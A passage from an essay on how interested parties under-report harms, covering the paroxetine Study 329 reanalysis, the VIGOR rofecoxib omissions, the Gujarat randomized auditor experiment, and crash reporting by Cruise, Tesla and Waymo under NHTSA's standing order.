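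Some of the lost records look like carelessness. In the forms they checked, Le Noury and colleagues found 159 side effects for paroxetine, but the company had copied only 136 into its list. It missed 14% of the side effects for paroxetine and 13% for the placebo. A company trying to hide its drug's dangers would have little reason to lose a similar share from the placebo group. But 12 of the 23 missing paroxetine entries were psychiatric problems, so the mistakes still affected the harms that mattered most.

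### The replies from GSK and the original authors

In 2013 GSK told the reanalysts that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. When the reanalysis appeared, the company pointed out that it had provided the data. According to Kelland's *Analysis of Antidepressant Paxil Finds Data on Teen Risk Was Held Back*, GSK also agreed that young people should not take paroxetine. It said the increased risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour was widely known and the label had carried warnings for more than a decade.

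Ten of the original authors defended their work in more detail in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They objected that MedDRA had not been available to them, and that the reanalysts had checked a non-random selection of forms and counted side effects over a longer period. They also accused the reanalysts of bias. Healy had testified against GSK in court, and another reanalyst, Jon Jureidini, had worked for lawyers suing the company.

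Le Noury and colleagues did have a conflict of interest, which they disclosed. They say they coded the side effects without knowing which treatment each patient had taken, although the original authors dispute this. The selection of forms matters less for the number of suicidal patients, because the reanalysis took that number from the company's report on the whole trial. The original authors could also have described these patients as "suicidal" in a table without using the MedDRA dictionary.

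The original authors have a stronger case when they criticise the reanalysts for refusing to apply statistical tests to harms. Without some allowance for chance, a reader could take any difference between two small groups for a side effect. But a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a drug is safe. The authors cite an analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found no significant increase in suicidal behaviour or thoughts in Study 329. Its 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.42 to 33.21, so the trial was compatible with anything from less than half the risk to 33 times the risk. When the FDA pooled the trials of similar antidepressants in young people, the relative risk was 1.96, with an interval from 1.28 to 2.98.

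Le Noury and colleagues call the article largely ghostwritten, while the original authors say that academics wrote most of it in collaboration with the company. Either way, the authors were not independent of the company whose drug they were judging.

### Harms missing from other articles

A more famous article left out three heart attacks because of a cut-off date. In 2000, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*, which reported the results of a trial called VIGOR. The drug company Merck had paid for the trial to show that its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. Each drug was given to about 4,000 patients. The article's percentages corresponded to four heart attacks on naproxen and 17 on rofecoxib, but the true number on rofecoxib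 was 20.

The authors said that the three heart attacks happened after their cutoff date for counting heart problems, but they had kept counting stomach problems for another month. All three patients belonged to a group the authors had described as low-risk, so leaving out their heart attacks made rofecoxib look safe for most people. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. In a 2005 expression of concern, editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the article, wrote that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

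Omissions like these are common. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of journal articles with trial summaries for 142 studies of psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths in the summaries (62%) and eight of the 15 suicides.

Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) reviewed many such comparisons in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care Interventions*. Eleven of the studies they reviewed compared the number of side effects in published and unpublished accounts of the same trials. The published accounts left out between 43% and 100% of the side effects, with a median of 64%. Researchers may be more likely to make such comparisons for drugs they already suspect, so the share left out for an ordinary drug could be smaller.

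Golder and colleagues also compared 20 pooled analyses with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of them more precise but seldom changed the direction or statistical significance of the result. This fits with the 64% if articles tend to omit similar shares of the side effects in both groups, as Study 329 did. The finding is less reassuring for rare harms. In two large groups of equal size, 30 cases against 15 would be hard to attribute to chance, but if two-thirds of the cases go unpublished, the remaining 10 against five could easily be due to chance.

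### Do outside assessors make a difference?

The usual protection against biased judgements is blinding. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. The 36% exaggeration in the review of study design biases comes from its results. Misjudging about 3% of patients in a typical trial was enough to produce the bias.

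Large trials often go further and ask a central committee to check the local doctors' diagnoses. This is expensive and seems to make little difference, on average, to the estimated treatment effect. A Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), compared the estimates from the two sets of diagnoses in 47 trials. The ratio of the two odds ratios averaged 1.00, where 1.00 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

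The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors who knew the treatment with assessors who did not. The Cochrane review compared local doctors with a committee, and in many of its trials the local doctors were blinded too, so they may have made mistakes but could not easily favour one treatment.

Suppose blinded local doctors diagnose 60 heart attacks on a drug and 40 on a placebo, in groups of equal size. A committee rejects 10% of the diagnoses in each group, leaving 54 and 36. It has corrected ten errors, but the drug still raises the risk by half.

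Now suppose that the local doctors know who took the drug and dismiss six heart attacks in that group as indigestion. They report 54 heart attacks in that group and 40 in the other, so the drug appears to raise the risk by 35% instead of 50%. A committee that sees only the reported cases could confirm every diagnosis without detecting the bias. To find the six missing cases, it would need to examine patients the doctors hadn't reported, much as the nurse in Zurich did when checking the surgeons' records.

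Blinding can also fail when side effects reveal the treatment. In Study 329, 45% of patients on imipramine had a dry mouth, compared with 14% on the placebo, so an experienced doctor could often have guessed who was taking imipramine. Le Noury and colleagues found several cases in which doctors learned the treatment before judging whether it had caused a side effect. One doctor, knowing that a suicidal patient was on the placebo, attributed the suicidal event to the treatment because it had not worked.

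The main problem in Study 329 was that "emotional lability" was too vague a term to show that a patient was suicidal. Even perfect blinding would not have solved this, because the term was equally vague for patients on paroxetine and on placebo. Coders who don't know which treatment a patient received can still use a dictionary that makes a serious harm hard to recognise.

### Registration, raw data and regulators

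Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of many trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. They must list all serious side effects by group, whether or not they think the drug caused them. This makes it harder to leave a death or a heart attack out of the public record. But companies may still omit non-serious side effects that affect no more than 5% of patients in every group, much as the 2001 article did, and they still choose the terms used to describe side effects.

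Journals have also tightened their standards. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated the checklist that many medical journals ask researchers to follow when reporting trials. Researchers should now explain how they defined and looked for harms, report all harms in each group and say where others can get the data. Journals don't have to enforce the checklist, and it is too recent for anyone to know how much it has changed published articles.

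Access to raw data is the most powerful check because outsiders can read what the doctors themselves wrote. The European drug regulator began publishing clinical study reports in 2016, though it suspended most of this work from 2018 to 2023. GSK has promised to publish the results of all its studies. However, few people have the time or money to use such data. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) cites a review that found only 37 published reanalyses of clinical trials, five of them by researchers unconnected to the original team. About a third of the 37 reached different conclusions from the original articles.

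Regulators can demand data that other readers never see, and they acted long before the reanalysis. In 2002 an FDA reviewer called Study 329 a "failed trial" because neither drug had clearly outperformed the placebo. British regulators advised against giving such antidepressants to children in 2003, and the FDA added its strongest warning in 2004. Later articles were also more explicit. *Paroxetine treatment in children and adolescents with major depressive disorder* (2006), published in the same journal as the 2001 article, counted suicidal behaviour and thoughts by name. It reported them in two of 104 patients on paroxetine and one of 102 on the placebo, excluding the period when patients were coming off the drugs.

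But doctors learn about drugs from articles and salespeople as well as regulators. According to the New York attorney general's office, US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, the year of the FDA review. GSK's marketing had described the trial as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

Regulators also depend on what companies send them. In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The missing data included results from two studies of the drug's effects on the heart.

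The 2001 article went uncorrected for 24 years. The journal's editor investigated in 2010 and decided to do nothing. On 30 September 2025, three weeks after the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, the journal attached an expression of concern. The notice mentions concerns without explaining what they are, as Peter Doshi of *The BMJ* complained in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

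A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had no legal standing to bring it, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the article was accurate, and the journal had not finished its own review. Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that Murgatroyd has since filed a new case. Murgatroyd no longer asks for a retraction, only that Elsevier warn customers about the article before they pay to read it.

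## Factories in Gujarat and the auditors they paid

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a company's own data can require the company to hire an outside auditor. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's work by reporting bad news, so it has much the same stake in a favourable report as the company.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes these incentives. They ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with its environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

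### Audits cheaper than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to be audited every year. An auditor visited the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

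Sampling and laboratory testing cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time) for a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Factories that reported a price had paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Because these prices were below the cost of testing, many auditors probably made up at least some of their readings. If an auditor and a factory had agreed on the result in advance, taking measurements would have wasted money, and an auditor who insisted on taking them would have been too expensive to hire.

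The board, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because the board did nothing with the reports. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives".

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

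- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
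- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest audits were under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other 240 factories near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors, and they did not share the results with the board or use them to set anyone's pay. They favoured factories whose auditors also worked under the new rules, which makes the two groups easier to compare. But these auditors may have been more or less honest than other auditors.

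### Readings just under the limit

Each reading concerns one pollutant at one factory, and the percentages below cover all the air and water pollutants together.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Backcheck readings over the legal limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings over the legal limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors reported at most 35% of the violations under the old rules and at most 86% under the new ones. The true rates may be lower because pollution varies from day to day, and some of the violations auditors reported may not be among those the backchecks found.

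Auditors, unlike backcheckers, made appointments, so a factory could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then have recorded a misleadingly low figure. But factories under the new rules had at least as much reason to do this, and the difference between auditors and backcheckers there was only 5.4 points. Running the filters just for audits can therefore explain only a small part of the 28.8-point difference at the other factories.

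The auditors' figures for airborne particles look especially suspicious. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheckers' readings. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit, while backcheckers reported 59%.

Readings can bunch below a limit without false reporting. Factories might clean their smoke just enough to comply, because cleaning it further costs money, or a lenient regulator might have chosen a limit that most factories could just meet. In both cases, the backchecks would have bunched below the limit too, but they varied widely.

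The backchecks also included more very low readings than the audits did. Some auditors therefore seem to have reported more pollution than there was, even though this didn't help their clients. That would make sense if they had measured nothing and written down a safe number. A figure just under the limit shows compliance without looking too good. Some students in Zurich similarly claimed four francs when they could have claimed five. Duflo and colleagues add that properly documenting a very low reading would have cost the auditor more.

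Some auditors probably still invented figures under the new rules. In the group under those rules, 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

### The same auditors under both sets of rules

The new rules might have worked only by attracting unusually honest auditors. If so, a regulator who introduced the rules everywhere would soon run out of such auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test this because nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once.

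Across all audit reports, readings were 15 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the new rules. The difference was 18 points when the researchers compared each audit firm's reports under the new rules with its own reports under the old ones. The same firms therefore reported more violations when they no longer stood to lose business by being honest. Higher fees are unlikely to have caused this just by paying for better work, because a firm could have spent the extra money on all its audits.

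There are two reasons for caution. First, an audit firm can employ several teams, so it might have sent its most careful people to the factories where it expected backchecks. Second, the researchers could compare audits directly with backchecks for far fewer readings, and in that comparison the difference within firms was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

In Moore and colleagues' laboratory study, accountants only slightly favoured a client they had been told to imagine. In Gujarat, where real money was at stake, changing the auditors' incentives removed about four-fifths of the false reports. However, the new fees also covered the cost of taking measurements. Under the old rules, an auditor who took no samples may not have known that a factory was over the limit. But the old fees were low, probably because factories wanted a favourable report rather than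 a measurement, so financial interests may have caused much of that ignorance too.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few factories to test each one separately. Two comparisons give some clues, though neither was randomised. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a recent backcheck, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

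The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher fee and still measure nothing. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business.

### Which factories cut their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and most of the improvement was in wastewater. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for much of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those factories' records of earlier violations.

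The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

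Honest auditors also make no difference when a factory files no report. In each year of the experiment, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group didn't file one. Some had closed or said that the scheme did not apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories under the old rules were avoiding it.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries, and that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors after more than two years. Random assignment each year would be awkward for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and perhaps for auditors of AI models.

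### What Gujarat adopted

The board approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, so it took effect only in January 2015. J-PAL, a research network that helped run the experiment, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. But the board introduced only random assignment and fixed fees, not the backchecks. Officials still checked the reports themselves and did not send anyone to repeat the measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment.

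A former official told 3ie that the board had first adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thinks that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have hindered adoption. The board did lack staff. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, according to *Other important issues*, part of a 2022 review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG).

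CAG also examined 26 audit reports from the years after the reform. The auditors' figures for chimney emissions did not match those from the board's inspections and from automatic monitors. This suggests that nobody was routinely comparing the sources, although the board had at least two of them. Outsiders couldn't compare them because the audit reports were not public. CAG does not explain how large the differences were or whether the auditors' figures were lower, so the mismatch is not evidence that auditors were still inventing readings.

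Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's system but kept their own, under which factories certify their own compliance once a year. India has since adopted part of the reform nationally. Under the Environment Audit Rules of 2025, registered auditors receive their assignments at random, according to the legal news site TaxTMI. In March 2026 the environment ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of certifying and monitoring auditors. Private auditors may now visit factories and verify compliance, and environmentalists fear this will leave industry unchecked, the Hindustan Times reports in *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden*.

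### More inspections and automatic monitors

During the audit experiment, the same researchers also tested whether more inspections by the board itself would reduce pollution (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The board doubled its rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories and picked the targets of the extra visits at random. These factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance improved only slightly.

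Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers' model suggests that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random checks seem better suited to auditors, any of whom might be inventing figures, than to factories, most of which are not dirty enough for the board to punish severely. But officials also had poor information about which factories polluted most, and more accurate audits could have given them better information.

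Automatic monitors inside chimneys could in principle make auditors unnecessary. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) compared 141 factories in Surat that had to install monitors and send the readings to the board with 139 that did not yet have to. The researchers detected no effect on pollution. They could easily have missed a modest one, since they had calculated that they would need 350 factories to reliably detect a cut of about 20%.

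The readings also had few consequences. The board could not punish a factory based on its monitor alone. Each week it texted the five worst performers, followed by letters and meetings if they did not improve. It took its own sample only after four bad weeks in a row.

The monitors did not remove the factories' influence over the figures either. Each monitor has to be calibrated against a manual sample, and the factories paid for this. In 2017 the board noticed that monitors calibrated by factories gave consistently lower readings than earlier manual inspections had suggested. After independent calibration, the factories' measured emissions were much higher.

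In a later experiment in Surat, the government required 317 large coal-burning factories to install monitors, and half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in which they needed permits for the particles they emitted, according to Outlook Business' *Gujarat’s Pollution Market Cuts Emissions by 30%*. Higher readings therefore cost these factories money. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* that they emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Such a market gives factories a stronger reason to cut pollution, but also to make their monitors read low, so independent calibration matters even more.

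## Driverless-car companies reporting crashes

Driverless-car companies report a kind of harm that often has witnesses. People usually know when a car has hit them, whereas people who live near a factory can't tell how much dust its smoke contains. But the companies hold the best evidence, because their cars' cameras and sensors record what happened.

### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes, the most serious within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems like those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving under certain conditions. It also covers the more common "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's "Full Self-Driving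 (Supervised)", which steers and brakes while a human driver keeps watch.

The current rules come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to crashes on public roads:

| Worst result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
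| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Hospitals often write their own definitions of harm, but driverless-car companies must use the regulator's, two of which make it harder to avoid reporting. The deadline runs from when a company receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the claim. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave one out because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

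NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The written account matters most because the other fields seldom show what the car did wrong. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

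The 2025 amendment replaced the one-day deadline with five days, added the $1,000 threshold and dropped driver-assistance crashes whose worst result was a towed car. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but it also lets a company hide a crash by staying silent, when before it had to make a false statement. Participants in the die-roll experiments could not stay silent. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about underreporting.

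In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order and predicts about 9,100 new crash reports a year. The agency rejected requests to make companies report their mileage or get their reports independently verified. It argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it already looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

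Those sources work better for robotaxis than for driver assistance. A police officer can see that a car has no driver, but not whether a human driver had the assistance switched on half a minute before the crash. Often only the manufacturer's data can show that. Without mileage, the reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate, just as pilots' reports of near-collisions can't be used to calculate how often those happen. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not as a way to compare companies.

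### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise could reasonably blame the other driver for the first impact, but it left out the dragging, which its own software caused.

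Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. The company had noticed the harm, recognised it and had it on video within hours, so the reporting failed at the point where Cruise had to pass the information on.

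Cruise told the press that its car had braked aggressively to reduce the impact, and did not correct the story once it knew more. In meetings with officials, employees tried to show a 45-second video that included the car dragging the pedestrian, but internet problems cut it short, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). The employees did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

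California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, said it heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise said it had already shown the department the whole video at their first meeting. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### Bad communication or an attempt to mislead?

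The law firm found no intentional deception, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

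It is hard to believe that Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports by oversight, because so many people knew about it and it was so obviously the worst part of the crash for the company. A bad connection may explain why officials missed part of a video, but it can't explain the omission from the reports, where mentioning the dragging would have taken only a sentence. Poor coordination is a better innocent explanation, since whoever filled in the form may have assumed that NHTSA already had the video.

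Neither account is fully independent of the company. Cruise and GM paid for the inquiry, though it harshly criticised Cruise's leaders. Cruise made its admission as part of a deal, so no court tested the evidence of intent, and companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. The prosecutors' case also doesn't show that everyone who stayed silent meant to deceive. Some employees may have sincerely thought that playing the video was enough disclosure.

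Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge as long as the company meets certain terms. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) says NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In January, Cruise (2024) had also offered to settle with California's utilities commission, which later approved a $112,500 penalty.

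These sums, about $2.1 million in total, were small for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Other companies might see this as a reason to disclose bad crashes, since concealment can destroy a business if regulators find out. But Cruise's managers may have feared that they would lose the permits even if they gave an honest account, and a company with the same fear might still conceal a crash.

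### Tesla's late reports

A company can also fail to report a crash on time because it has not looked at its own data. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla in August 2025 after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

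NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, lists about 120 reports that may have been late. The agency asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, which outages or faulty parts had interrupted the data, and whether the company had finished searching its older records. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered. News coverage can thus alert a regulator to a possible gap in reporting, though Tesla may not have been required to report that crash.

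Tesla filed the late reports itself, which counts against the idea that it was trying to hide those crashes. But the dispute shows a weakness in deadlines that start when a company learns of a harm. If crash data sits unread on a server for months, the company could argue that it didn't know about the crashes. NHTSA's definition of notice includes reports sent by the vehicle, which makes that argument harder, but the agency still has to find out when the data arrived.

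Outsiders can't judge Tesla's explanation. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answer secret permanently, arguing that competitors could exploit the information and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

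Two senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, raised further objections in a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly withheld details of its crashes from the public, and that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Automatic reports could therefore miss severe crashes more often than mild ones, whereas surgeons and Zurich's residents reported severe harms more often than mild ones. Police, journalists and lawyers will tell Tesla about many of the worst crashes anyway, though they may not be able to tell it whether the software was on.

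The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, also criticises Tesla's published safety statistics. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. If two equally safe groups of cars each had 10 airbag crashes and 20 tow-aways over the same distance, comparing the first group's airbag crashes with the second group's tow-aways would make the first look twice as safe. Tesla also counted a crash only if the system had been on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.

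### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes more of its data and uses its reports to NHTSA as the basis for its safety claims. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
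|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The crash figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss the crashes that nobody reports. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate for these crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

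This correction favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. In Los Angeles the reduction would fall further, from 65% to 49%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place, so a national estimate could be wrong for any one city.

But leaving out the correction would be unfair to Waymo, whose count includes alleged injuries that no police officer recorded and is therefore more complete than the uncorrected count for human drivers. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbags. If human drivers fail to report some of those crashes too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The airbag result is a useful check because it shows a large reduction without relying on the 32% figure.

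### How wrong could Waymo's count be?

Waymo reported about 180 injury crashes. By its corrected figures, human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, its reports would include only 18% of its injury crashes, or 26% without the correction. Reporting rates were that low among the surgeons in Peponis and colleagues' study, but those surgeons' patients were under anaesthetic. The people in the other car know about the crash and can call the police, a lawyer or a journalist.

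Smaller errors are more plausible. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended order is narrower. If another car bumps a robotaxi from behind and does less than $1,000 of damage, and a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the order doesn't require a report. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, more than any other type, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since the rule changed. Waymo may report these minor crashes anyway. The narrower rule can't affect the airbag figures, because companies must still report every crash in which an airbag goes off.

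The 95% reduction in serious injuries also depends on Waymo's own initial judgement of severity. Waymo requests the police report only for crashes that it has already described to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and then counts those that the police classify the same way. If it described a serious injury as moderate, the crash would be left out of the count. Waymo counted about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If it had wrongly described six more, the true reduction would be about 84%, which is still very large.

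Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo publishes an identifier for each crash, so researchers can look up the matching report on NHTSA's website, request police records and recalculate the rates. It also publishes its mileage and the data behind its local comparisons. The mileage is Waymo's own figure, but it would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference in injury crashes.

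Even with the data, someone has to choose what to compare. Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a robotaxi could beat it without being safer than a sober person in a new car. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically reliable difference in deaths.

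### Evidence from outside the companies

Insurance claims are useful because the people who file them want compensation and have no reason to protect Waymo. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo, found that over 3.8 million miles Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo's cars were compared only with recent car models, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

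These studies are not fully independent, since Waymo helped with the research. Claims also measure legal responsibility, not just harm. A driver who rear-ends a robotaxi knows that its cameras recorded the collision and may not bother to claim, so some of the reduction could come from better evidence rather than better driving. The airbag count doesn't have this problem because it includes crashes regardless of who was to blame. The two sources have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it much harder to believe that Waymo's advantage comes from hidden crashes.

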